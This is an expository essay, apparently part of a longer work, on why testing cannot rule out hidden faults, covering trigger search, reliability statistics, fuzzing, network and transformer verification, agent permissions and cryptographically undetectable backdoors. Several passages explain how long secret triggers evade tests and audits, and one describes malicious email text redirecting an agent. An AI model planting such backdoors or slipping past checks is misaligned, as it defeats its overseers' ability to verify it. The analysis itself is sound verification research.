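### A program that passes all the tests

Suppose a program P meets its specification, and we have any finite set of test inputs for it. If the number of possible inputs is unlimited, we can pick an input x₀ that is not in the test set and on which the specification forbids something. We can then write a program that does the forbidden thing when its input is x₀ and runs P otherwise. This program passes every test in the set but has an unintended function.

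Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help. Suppose someone tests P this way and stops after finitely many tests. We pick x₀ from the inputs she didn't try. When she tests the altered program, it returns the same outputs as P at every step, so she makes the same choices and never tries x₀.

Like the assessor with two copies of Faller's software, this tester lacks information. But in the proof, we choose the bad program after the tests. If we choose the program first, one suitable test is enough to expose it, which is why Perlis could also be right.

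The argument assumes that the inputs are unlimited and that the tester has only black-box access. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if there are only N possible inputs, a tester can show that the program has no bugs by trying them all. She must try every one, because even after N − 1 tests the last input could still trigger a bug. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states a corresponding limit for language models. In the worst case, a sound black-box check needs a number of queries proportional to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with the length of text allowed.

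Choosing tests at random doesn't avoid the limit either. If a tester runs k tests on a program with N possible inputs, choosing them by any random method, the average input has at most a k/N chance of being tested. At least one input therefore has a chance no higher than that, and someone planting a backdoor could use it as the trigger.

The second assumption fails if the tester can read the code. Suppose she sees that a temperature converter only multiplies its input by one fixed number and adds another, using exact arithmetic. A graph of its outputs must then be a straight line, and two points determine a line. If the program turns 0 degrees Celsius into 32 degrees Fahrenheit and 100 into 212, it is right for every temperature, whereas without the code the same tests would show only that it is right for those two.

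Other kinds of advance knowledge can have the same effect. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) considers a tester who knows that the program is on a finite list that includes a correct program. For each wrong program on the list, she needs only one input on which it differs from the correct one, so a finite number of tests is enough. The paper also proves that the expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the length of the list.

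Chow's *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* considers only a program's control structure, and only where a finite-state machine can model it. Finitely many tests can be enough here because of a result from automata theory. If two such machines, with a and b states, ever respond differently to the same inputs, they do so on some sequence of at most a + b − 1 inputs. Suppose a device accepts a 0 or a 1 at each step, its specification describes a machine with ten states, and the device has at most ten states. The tester can then run all 2^19 = 524,288 sequences of 19 steps, restarting the device each time, and will find any difference. But she has to know the ten-state limit from some other source. A device with more states could pass every one of these tests and enter a hidden mode after 32 steps.

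### Test sets that prove correctness

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), John Goodenough and Susan Gerhart proved a theorem that seems to contradict Dijkstra. They wrote that properly structured tests can show that a program has no errors.

The theorem concerns criteria, which are rules for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough. A criterion is reliable for a program if the program passes either all the test sets that satisfy it or none of them. It is valid if at least one of those sets reveals an error whenever the program has one. If a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing one test set that satisfies it proves the program correct. If the program had an error, it would fail at least one of these sets because the criterion is valid, and would therefore fail all of them because the criterion is reliable.

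Suppose a program should double a whole number but squares it instead. It gives the right answer only for 0 and 2. The criterion "test either 0 or 2" is reliable, because the program always passes, but not valid, because neither test reveals the error. The criterion "test any one number from 0 to 4" is valid, because 3 reveals the error, but not reliable, because 2 does not. The criterion "test any one number above 2" is both reliable and valid, because every such number reveals the error.

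Whether a criterion is reliable or valid depends on the error, which the tester doesn't know about yet. If the program added 2 instead of squaring, it would be right only for 2, and "test either 0 or 2" would become valid but no longer reliable. Zhu and colleagues report, citing work by Elaine Weyuker and Thomas Ostrand, that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program. If a criterion isn't valid, none of its test sets reveals an error, so the program passes them all, which makes the criterion reliable. Showing that a criterion is reliable therefore doesn't show that its tests can reveal an error.

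William Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion is both reliable and valid for every program. The step-counting program illustrates this, since no algorithm can compute how many tests each version needs.

Goodenough and Gerhart accepted that their theorem is useful only if someone can show that a particular test is reliable. The tester of the temperature converter can show this because she knows from the code that its outputs form a straight line. After Howden's result, researchers turned to criteria that are practical but don't guarantee correctness.

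### Searching for one trigger

Suppose a program misbehaves on exactly one 32-bit number, like the one that opened the debug mode in Faller's example. There are 2^32 such numbers, about 4.3 billion, so a million random tests have a chance of about 0.00023 of including the right one. But a computer that runs a million tests a second can try them all in about 72 minutes. Longer triggers quickly put this out of reach:

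| Length of trigger | Chance that a million random tests find it | Time to try every value at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 72 minutes |
| 64 bits | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 585,000 years |
| 128 bits | 2.9 × 10⁻³³ | 10²⁵ years |

On average, the search finds the trigger halfway through. Adding computers shortens the search in proportion to their number, but a million of them would still need about 10¹⁹ years for a 128-bit trigger.

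A programmer can build a long trigger out of short numbers. If the program requires two particular 32-bit numbers in a row, the tester has 2^64 combinations to try. If the trigger only switches a mode, as in Faller's example, each test must also include some ordinary inputs afterwards, which could make the search many times slower.

### What a run of clean tests supports

Testing can put a limit on how often a program fails. Let p be the probability that the program fails on one randomly chosen input. If the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n of them is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with n passes, set this chance to 5%:

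(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so np is about −ln 0.05, or 2.996. The limit on p is therefore about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the program fails on less than 0.1% of inputs. For 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6/n.

The 95% describes the testing method, which would produce 3,000 passes at most 5% of the time if the true failure rate were 0.1% or more. The probability that the rate is below 0.1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester believed beforehand.

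The claim holds in real use only if the tester draws the inputs the way users will. Suppose 1% of a shop's transactions are refunds and the tester never tries a refund. The program could fail on every refund and still pass 3,000 tests, and its failure rate in use would be ten times the supposed limit. The tester must also recognise a wrong answer, and the program must not change after the tests.

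Even a correct limit on a program's failure rate can allow many failures. A program that handles a million transactions a day and fails on 0.1% of them fails a thousand times a day.

### One failure in a billion flights

For some software, even one failure in a million uses is too many. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure every ten billion hours on average. They calculate that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. By the 3/n rule, claiming this reliability with 95% confidence would require 30 billion hours of testing without a failure.

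Engineers have tried to reach such figures indirectly, for example by fixing each bug as it appears, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli apply this method to data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% to under 0.1% of inputs as its testers removed bugs. A flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would need a failure rate below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued perfectly, the testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that rate, and finding the last of them would take 340,000 years.

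A second approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Testing also can't show that failures are independent at the low failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for a hundred years and probably see no coincident failure, although such failures would be about a thousand times as frequent as independence would predict.

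Systems that rarely have to act can be exceptions. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing correspond to the million years. They set these cases aside because such systems are usually not real-time, and because slower systems tend to take longer over each input. Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, arguing that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. But he doesn't expect quantification to be practical in every case.

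Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels people can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". In 1993 he and Lorenzo Strigini made a related argument in terms of belief. Suppose a tester has no idea of the failure rate and initially treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of n passes is then 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m passes is 1/(n + m + 1). After n passes, the chance of m more is therefore (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is about one half when m equals n. So after a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of another thousand is about one half, and confidence in a billion requires evidence other than testing.

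### Residual risk in fuzzing

A fuzzer automatically generates huge numbers of inputs, runs another program on them and usually checks for crashes. If it has run for a week without finding a crash, its user would like to know how likely the next input is to cause one.

Marcel Böhme, a computer scientist who studies fuzzing, adapted a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs, and 20 of them each took a route through the program that no other input took. The method estimates a 20 in a million chance that the next input will take a new route.

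The last of the million inputs took a new route only if no other input took the same one. If the fuzzer always draws its inputs from the same distribution, each input was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one took a new route is the share of inputs whose route occurs only once. If every remaining crash lies on an unseen route, the chance of a crash is no greater than this share.

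In practice both conditions can fail. Dividing by x − 77,777 causes a crash for only one value of x, and that value follows the same path through the code as every other until the crash. Most modern fuzzers also change the distribution of their inputs as they run, because they keep any input that reaches new code and make variations on it. Böhme and colleagues found that the simple estimates can then be much too low, since bugs become easier to reach as the fuzzer adapts, and they developed estimates that correct for this.

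The same ability to learn can make a fuzzer far better than random testing at finding triggers. Suppose a program checks a 32-bit number one byte at a time, and the fuzzer can see how many of these checks an input passes. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the fuzzer needs at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 attempts instead of 4.3 billion. For a 128-bit trigger, it needs at most 4,096. The fuzzer loses this advantage if the program compares the whole number in a single step, because it can no longer see partial progress.

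### When somebody chooses the input

The 3/n bound applies to how often a program fails on inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. A program with one 32-bit trigger will almost certainly pass 3,000 random tests, and the conclusion that it fails on less than 0.1% of random inputs will be true. But an attacker who knows the trigger can make the program fail every time by supplying that input.

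Ladkin shows that software of this kind can even satisfy a demanding safety standard, IEC 61508. If all 32-bit inputs are equally likely, the chance of entering the debug mode is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per input, which is below the failure probability of 10⁻⁸ that the standard allows at its strictest level. For continuously operating systems, however, that limit applies to each hour, so the software would exceed it if it received more than about 40 random inputs an hour. Whoever planted the debug mode could avoid this by using a longer trigger. Ladkin does not think the good statistics are a reason to accept such software.

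Accidental bugs are usually easier to find by chance, because a mistake often affects a whole range of inputs, such as all negative numbers. Widespread use also exposes rare bugs. If a million devices each received one random 32-bit number a second, one would receive the trigger about every 72 minutes. But a careful attacker can choose a trigger that no ordinary user would enter.

Keeping the tests secret helps a little. A supplier who knows the test list can choose a trigger that isn't on it. Secret random tests might include it, but the chance is negligible if the trigger is 128 bits long.

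### Coverage and code reading

A tester who has the code can measure how much of it the tests have run. Zhu and colleagues describe several such measures. Statement coverage is the share of statements that ran in at least one test. Branch coverage measures whether the tests took each side of every decision, and path coverage measures whether they took every complete route from the program's start to its end.

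These measures can expose a hidden function that the tests themselves miss. Suppose the code contains the line "if the input is 3,141,592,653, turn off the safety functions". After a million tests, the coverage report will probably show that the second half of the line has never run. A tester who reads the line can then enter the number and watch what happens. This works as well for a 128-bit number as for a 32-bit one.

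A large program leaves the auditor far more untested code to read. If tests run 90% of a million lines, 100,000 remain, and most of them may handle rare errors. Some may be impossible to reach, and no algorithm can always determine which.

Full coverage doesn't prove that a program is clean either. Consider this program, which has two switches:

1. Set d to 1.
2. If the first switch is on, set d to 0.
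3. If the second switch is on, divide 100 by d.

Two tests, one with only the first switch on and one with only the second on, together run every statement and take both sides of each decision. But the program divides by zero when both switches are on, and neither test covers that case.

Path coverage would catch this error, since it requires all four combinations. But the number of paths doubles with every further decision, and loops can make it unlimited. Even a test of every path may miss an error. The program that squares a number instead of doubling it has only one path, and it gives the right answer when tested with 2. Goodenough and Gerhart used examples to show that tests can cover every statement, decision or path and still miss errors.

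Testers can also judge a set of tests by planting faults. They make many copies of a program, each with a small change, and count how many fail at least one test. They leave out copies that still compute the same function as the original, although no algorithm can always identify these. The score measures how well the tests find faults like the planted ones. It is much weaker evidence that they would find a backdoor that responds to one input in four billion. In 1997, Zhu and colleagues wrote that the exact relationship between any of these measures and the correctness or reliability of the tested program was still unclear.

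Reading can deal with combinations that testing can't. Dijkstra considers a program with N successive decisions, each choosing between two actions. There are 2^N routes through it, and following each one separately takes N × 2^N steps of reasoning. A reader who instead works out what each decision accomplishes, whichever action is chosen, and then combines the results needs only 3N steps. For 20 decisions, that is 60 steps instead of about 21 million. This works only if the programmer has written each part so that a reader can summarise what it does, and a supplier with something to hide has good reason not to write it that way.

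At the 1969 conference, Peter Lucas of IBM's Vienna laboratory described an error in a compiler's handling of memory that his group had found using its formal method. The compiler's developers and IBM's product tests had both missed it, and Lucas thought that random tests would not easily have found it either. When asked how often such obscure errors turn up in practice, he replied that nobody knew, and that even if only one user met the error, the proof would have cost less than the repair.

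## Which of these limits apply to neural networks and AI agents

Dijkstra's way of reading a program works only if the programmer wrote it to be read, but programmers don't write a neural network's weights. Training adjusts these numbers, often billions of them, until the network's outputs are good enough. An auditor can therefore have the complete program and still find no explanation in it of what any part is for.

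A network is still a program, and the theorems apply to it as far as it meets their assumptions. The halting theorem and Rice's theorem assume unlimited memory and time. Whether an AI system has anything like that depends mostly on how people run it:

| System | Can an algorithm always tell whether some input leads to a given output? |
|---|---|
| Network of simple units that calculates once, on an input of fixed size | Yes, but no known method is fast in every case |
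| Transformer that reads a text of any length once, with fixed precision | Yes, but the worst cases are harder still |
| The same transformer, with numbers that gain digits as the text grows | No |
| Network that feeds its output back to itself for a limited number of steps | Yes, but the difficulty grows with the number of steps |
| The same network, with exact numbers and no limit on steps | No |
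| Model or agent with unlimited room to write | No |

### One pass through a small network

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output that sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, a and b, and three units, whose weighted sums are a − b, b and −b. The network adds the outputs of the first two units and subtracts the output of the third. The second and third units together always contribute b, and the first contributes a − b when a is larger and 0 otherwise, so the network outputs the larger of the two inputs.

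Bollig then gives a network of the same shape with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13, and says it is less clear what this one computes. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9, so it looks like a slightly inaccurate copy of the other network.

An auditor can calculate exactly how inaccurate the network is. Suppose the specification covers inputs from 0 to 10 and allows an error of at most 0.1. Each unit is either on or off, and as long as none of them switches, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so its extremes are easy to calculate. Three units allow at most eight combinations, and only three of these occur for inputs in this range. In two of them, the error never exceeds 0.07. In the third, where b is less than about 9% of a, the error can be much larger. For the inputs 10 and 0, the network outputs 10.853. It violates the specification for about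 4% of all input pairs, but not for 3 and 2 or for 4 and 9.

This method always gives the right answer, but the number of combinations doubles with each added unit. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300 of them, or about 10^90.

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general question of whether any input in a permitted range leads to an output in a forbidden range is NP-complete. A simplified version of the argument uses a puzzle with switches and a list of rules, such as "x, y or z is on" and "x is off or y is on". If 1 stands for "on" and 0 for "off", a unit that calculates 1 − x − y − z outputs 1 when all three switches are off, which breaks the first rule, and 0 otherwise. Where a rule includes "x is off", the unit uses 1 − x in place of x.

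The inputs can be any numbers from 0 to 1, so the network also needs a penalty for switches that are only partly on. Two more units per switch can calculate |2x − 1|, which is 1 only when x is 0 or 1, and the penalty is 1 − |2x − 1|. The network adds up all the broken rules and penalties, so it outputs 0 exactly when its inputs solve the puzzle. A method that could always determine quickly whether such a network can output 0 would also quickly solve the NP-complete problem of determining whether a puzzle of this kind has a solution.

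As with mono-operational permission systems, an auditor who finds a bad input can easily prove it to others, but there may be no short proof that no bad input exists. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) shows that deciding whether a bad input exists is still NP-complete when no layer of the network has more than four units.

Some networks use smooth curves such as tanh instead of ReLU. According to Bournez and colleagues, if these networks calculate with exact real numbers, whether such questions are decidable depends on contested mathematical hypotheses. Bournez and colleagues therefore study a version with a small tolerance, which is again NP-complete. Real computers avoid the problem by rounding, but this can make the result depend on the order of the additions. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. A proof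 about a network therefore has to cover the order in which the hardware adds.

NP-completeness concerns the worst cases, and existing tools can verify useful properties of real networks, such as whether small changes to an image can change its classification. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) reports substantial practical progress over the last decade in verifying simple feed-forward networks, but says that transformers are still largely out of reach.

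### Transformers and very long inputs

Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, a mechanism called attention brings in information from other positions.

If texts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so an algorithm can in principle try them all, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies transformers that read a text once and accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. It is decidable whether a given transformer of this kind accepts any text up to a given length. If that length is part of the input and not too large, the problem is NP-complete for the main kind of transformer in the paper.

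If the text has no maximum length, the answer depends on the transformer's precision. The question is undecidable if the transformer calculates with exact numbers, and even if the number of digits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. With a fixed number of digits it is decidable, because the transformer can label only finitely many positions differently and has to reuse its labels in a long text. But it is still NEXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. It has therefore been proven that no method can be fast in every case, while the corresponding claim for NP-complete problems still depends on an unproven assumption.

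Bergsträßer and colleagues study transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position, the one with the highest score. They prove that deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, even at fixed precision. This means the problem can be solved with an exponential amount of memory, and every other problem solvable with that much memory can be translated into it.

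The proof relies on counting. Suppose a transformer accepts only texts whose entries are numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a # after each entry. To check the numbering, each # attends to the previous # and compares the two numbers. For n-digit numbers, the transformer's size needs to grow only polynomially with n, but the shortest text it accepts has 2^n entries.

The text can also contain many such rows. Each entry then attends to the most recent entry with the same number, which is directly above it in the previous row. Rules about which symbols may appear next to or above each other can make each row record the state of a computer with 2^n memory cells at one step of a calculation. The transformer then accepts only a complete and correct record of the whole calculation. If the calculation counts through every number with 2^n binary digits, the record has at least 2^(2^n) rows,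 which is more than 10^308 for n = 10.

Nobody could type that text, and a model limited to a million tokens could not process it. A trigger that long would be useless to an attacker, so the results about texts of limited length matter more for models with a length limit. Language models also usually combine information from many positions instead of choosing one, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly such models can describe these texts.

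Particular programs can also be easier to check than the worst case. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) examines a small programming language that captures much of what transformers can do. One program in it checks whether the brackets in a text match by counting opening and closing brackets. Whether a program in this language accepts at least one text is undecidable, but Jiang and colleagues translated their test programs into a language that has good checking tools. Their software needed at most 300 seconds for each example, though the examples were tiny compared with a language model.

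### A network that feeds on its own output

Some systems apply the same network repeatedly. A network that steers a vehicle, for instance, affects the situation it steers in next. Bournez and colleagues study the simplest case, in which a small network takes four numbers as input and its four outputs become the next inputs. They show that such a network can simulate any Turing machine.

The network can store the machine's tape as the digits of a number. Bournez and colleagues use base 4, writing a 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and a 1 as the digit 3. The tape 011 becomes 0.133 in base 4, which is 0.484375 in decimal. The first symbol on the tape is 0 if the number is below a half and 1 if it is at least three quarters. The gap between these ranges lets the network tell them apart, even though its output can't jump suddenly as its input changes. To remove the symbol it has just read, the network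 multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts the digit.

One number stores the tape to the left of the machine's head, and another stores the rest of the tape and the machine's state. A third stores intermediate results. The fourth is an error flag, which rises above zero and stays there if the simulation ever reads a digit other than 1 or 3. The proof needs this flag because a verifier checks every input in a range, and most numbers contain other digits.

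Whether the network ever reaches a given range of outputs is therefore undecidable if nothing limits the number of steps. With a limit of T steps, the difficulty depends on how large T can be relative to the length of the question. If the question has to be at least T symbols long, the problem is NP-complete. If T is written in ordinary digits, 20 digits are enough to specify nearly 10^20 steps, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete.

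The undecidable case requires numbers with unlimited digits. A standard 64-bit number can store about 26 tape cells, so a real computer running this network simulates a machine with a very short tape.

### Models that write to themselves

A chatbot adds each token it produces to the text and rereads the text before choosing the next one. It can therefore use its output as scratch paper, much as a Turing machine uses its tape. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (2023) describes proofs by Pérez and colleagues, and later by Merrill and Sabharwal, about what this lets transformers compute. If they may write for a number of steps that is polynomial in the length of the question, they can answer exactly the yes-or-no questions that an ordinary computer can answer in polynomial time. With no limit on the steps, they can simulate any Turing machine.

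These results assume that the model can write and reread an unlimited amount of text. Many of the constructions also require the model's internal numbers to have more digits as the text grows, so that the model can tell distant positions apart. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them.

Deployed models don't meet the first assumption, because each has a context window, which limits how much text it can process at once. Suppose a model always outputs the most likely next token based on only the last 1,000 tokens. Its window has finitely many possible contents, so the model must eventually stop or repeat itself, like any finite machine.

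Most chatbots also choose their tokens partly at random. Unless the software excludes unlikely tokens, almost any text has some chance of appearing, however small. Nearly every model would then fail a specification that it must never produce a certain sentence, so the auditor has to ask for a limit on the sentence's probability instead.

### Agents with tools, files and permissions

In an AI agent, ordinary software runs a model in a loop. It passes the model's output to tools such as a browser, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that the software usually cuts off a single answer after a fixed number of tokens, but the loop may have no such limit. If the agent can save files, its memory isn't limited to the context window either. With unlimited storage and a model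 that never makes a mistake, the model could act as a Turing machine's table of rules and the files as its tape, so no algorithm can predict for every such agent whether it will ever take a given action.

A real agent has finite storage and usually a limit on how many times it can call the model. If that limit is 200 calls and the agent reads a limited amount each time, it has finitely many possible runs. But there are too many for an auditor to check, and much of what the agent reads will come from websites and other people, so the auditor has to allow for anything these sources could send.

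The safety problem of 1976 applies to agents that can create other agents and pass permissions to them. A designer can avoid the undecidable cases by choosing suitable rules. For example, the rules might let a coordinator create workers that can't create anything. Such rules have no cycle of types and can satisfy Sandhu's condition. The analysis assumes that subjects may use any commands in any order, so it covers the worst an agent could do with its permissions without anyone having to predict what the agent will do.

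Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic. In *SoK*, a survey of agent security, they argue that predicting whether an agent will carry out a sensitive action is equivalent to the halting problem, and that fixed permissions therefore can't govern agents. Their proof is another reduction from the halting problem. It uses an agent instructed to ignore everyone else, simulate a Turing machine M, and carry out a forbidden action called DELETE_ROOT if and only if M halts.

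The proof works if the agent can simulate M without error for as long as necessary, but it concerns what the agent will try to do. If the operating system does not let the agent delete the root folder, the attempt fails whether or not M halts, just as one of Schneider's monitors stops a program without predicting what it will do. Shi and colleagues object that a check of the next step can miss a harmless command that prepares for a harmful one, such as listing files before deleting them, but a system that checks every step will also check the deletion.

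Shi and colleagues also make a better argument, which doesn't depend on undecidability. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to find password-reset links, and malicious text in a message can switch the agent from one task to the other. A rule that only allows or forbids reading email is too coarse to distinguish these uses. They propose comparing the current trust in an agent with the risk of each action, and asking a person in doubtful cases. How well this works depends on whether anyone can measure that trust.

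### Containment, and machines that halt

Several authors have argued from computability theory that nobody can verify the safety of advanced AI. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues did so in 2021. As Melo and colleagues summarise it, they reduced the halting problem to the question of whether an AI system would harm humans. An argument of this form has three premises:

1. The system can run any program.
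2. Some program would cause harm.
3. To contain the system, an algorithm must always determine in advance whether running a given program would cause harm.

Evans's argument about viruses then applies, with harm in place of infection, so no such algorithm exists.

The first premise is false for any system with limited memory. The third premise is weaker, because a guard can refuse every program it can't clear, or let a program run and block the harmful action if it recognises the action in time. Recognising it in time may be difficult for reasons unrelated to computability. For example, a chemical recipe does no harm until somebody uses it.

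Melo and colleagues make a similar argument in a 2024 preprint. They assume that an AI model is a program and that a computable "judge" can decide whether any given output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for an arbitrary model whether all its outputs would pass the judge. They stress that this result concerns arbitrary models, and they recommend building systems from parts already proved safe.

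The simplest design from Melo and colleagues runs a judge on every output and replaces any output it rejects with a harmless stock answer. This works for every model that always finishes, without anyone having to analyse the model. But the judge has to be correct, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining it is the main difficulty.

The judge can't assess an output that never arrives, so Melo and colleagues also want every agent to reach a final state after a finite number of steps. A counter could force this by overriding the model after a set number of steps. They say that other properties of the agent, including its alignment, then become decidable too. This is true if one fixed limit applies to both the number of steps and the amount the agent reads. Halting alone is not enough, because the step-counting temperature converter always finishes, yet no algorithm can tell for every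 version whether it will ever delete files. Even with a fixed limit, the check may be too slow to be practical, as the results on iterated networks show.

Melo and colleagues expect the objection that real computers are finite. They reply that checking one computer would take a much bigger one, which would itself need checking, and so on. This regress is a problem for a checker that goes through every state, but not for a proof like the one for seL4.

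### A barrier that disappears when the checker can read

In another preprint, *No Certificate for Alignment*, Ayushi Agarwal (2026) argues that no checker of AI systems can be sound, complete and fast all at once, where "fast" means that it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system. Agarwal gives two reasons, which are meant to be independent.

The computational part of Agarwal's argument is that checking ReLU networks is NP-hard and checking transformers that can simulate any Turing machine is undecidable. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models are not strictly Turing-complete, because their context windows and precision are limited, so only the NP-hardness applies to them. If P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, NP-hardness rules out a checker that handles every network efficiently, but not one that handles a particular network or a well-chosen class.

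The other reason is statistical. Agarwal's example is a classifier that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above a threshold. The classifier counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Of two classifiers with thresholds 0.04 and 0.06, only the first is aligned, but they give different outputs only for inputs between those two numbers. A checker that tries only other inputs can't tell them apart, and Agarwal says no amount of computing power would change this.

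The statistical barrier in Agarwal's proof applies only to black-box checks, because the proof assumes a checker that can only send inputs and look at outputs. Agarwal's definition, however, gives the checker the system itself, so it can read the threshold and compare it with 0.05. That check is sound, complete and fast.

Even a black-box checker can tell which classifier is aligned in this example, because it is given the limit, 0.05. For the input 0.05, the aligned classifier outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. Agarwal also calculates how many aligned classifiers a checker must reject, but in that calculation the limit is set after the checker has chosen its inputs, whereas an auditor normally has the specification first. The statistical barrier is serious when a model has a secret trigger, because the specification then doesn't indicate which input a black-box tester should try.

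### One system or all finite systems

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues that restricting AI systems to finite machines doesn't solve the problem. He relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can confirm every logical statement that is true of all finite structures.

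A structure can be a finite grid that shows what is on a Turing machine's tape at each moment. For any machine M, one can write a statement that a grid is not a complete record of M running until it halts. This statement is true of every finite grid exactly when M never halts. Since no algorithm can confirm every case in which a machine never halts, none can confirm every statement of this kind that is true of all finite grids.

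An auditor normally needs to check one system, and Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that a single fixed, finite system can be checked, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. The theorem is about all finite systems together, with no limit on their size. If every configuration must fit on a given computer, there are finitely many, and the question is decidable.

He answers that a general AI system may rewrite itself, so an auditor needs to know that it will still be safe afterwards. He proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a modification preserves a safety property. He therefore concludes that only systems that have stopped changing what they compute can have a lasting certificate.

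This conclusion is too strong. Designers can borrow the idea of proof-carrying code and build a system that accepts a modification only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe and keeps the same rule. The system would have to refuse some harmless improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita counts this kind of restriction as a loss of generality. Whether that loss matters depends on how many useful improvements come with proofs, and his theorem doesn't cover that number.

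He also argues that one AI system can't solve the problem by supervising another, since a supervisor able to audit a general AI system must itself be one and would need its own supervisor. But if the supervised system has to supply proofs, its supervisor can be much simpler than it is, because a proof checker can be a small program with no knowledge of the system whose proofs it checks.

### An AI system as the checker

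An AI system that searches for the proofs or gives the verdicts has the same limits as any other checker. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) show how these limits apply to a checker that may answer "don't know". They call the checker accurate if it never makes a false claim, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate.

The argument uses a program G that takes two inputs, a program P and a record T. G tests whether T is a genuine record of the checker running on P and classifying it as always halting. If it isn't, G stops. If it is, G runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different output from P's. If the checker is accurate, P halts whenever G runs it, so G always halts too.

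The checker can never certify that G always halts. If it did, running G on its own text and the record of that verdict would require G to give an output different from its own, which is impossible. Anyone who trusts the checker can prove that G always halts, but the checker itself has to answer "don't know".

This has little practical effect on audits. G is a contrived program that contains a description of the checker, and a different checker could clear it. Panigrahy and Sharan also say that their result doesn't exclude looser forms of accuracy and trust, which may be good enough for many uses.

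Großmann (2026), in the preprint *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites several of these results, including those of Agarwal and of Bergsträßer and colleagues, to support his claim that alignment can't be solved. He acknowledges that they concern the worst case and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. They therefore can't establish his conclusion on their own. He also argues, independently of these results, that there may be no fixed standard against which to verify a system, because people's values conflict and change over time, and the use of AI may itself change them. The theorems don't address this problem, because they assume that the auditor has a complete and exact specification.

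## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Undecidability does not apply to a model of fixed size, and NP-completeness implies only that some networks are hard to check, so a given network may be easy. Cryptography, however, provides ways to generate problems that are hard almost every time, except for someone who holds a secret. A supplier can use such problems to hide a backdoor in a network with a single hidden layer. An auditor may then have all the weights, and even a method that would eventually work, but not enough time to run it.

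### A guessing game

Suppose a supplier tosses a coin to decide whether to train a model honestly or with a modified procedure that plants a backdoor. A checker then examines the model and guesses which procedure produced it. A blind guess is right half the time.

The checker's advantage is the rate at which it answers "backdoored" for backdoored models minus the rate at which it does so for clean ones. If these rates are 80% and 79%, its advantage is 0.01 and it wins the game 50.5% of the time.

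Backdoored and clean models are computationally indistinguishable if every checker that runs in polynomial time has a negligible advantage. "Polynomial time" and "negligible" are both defined relative to a size n, such as the number of inputs to the network. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below each of 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on, as 2⁻ⁿ does. The definition guarantees nothing for a network of any particular size, so whoever plants the backdoor has to make n large enough, much as designers of encryption have to make keys long enough.

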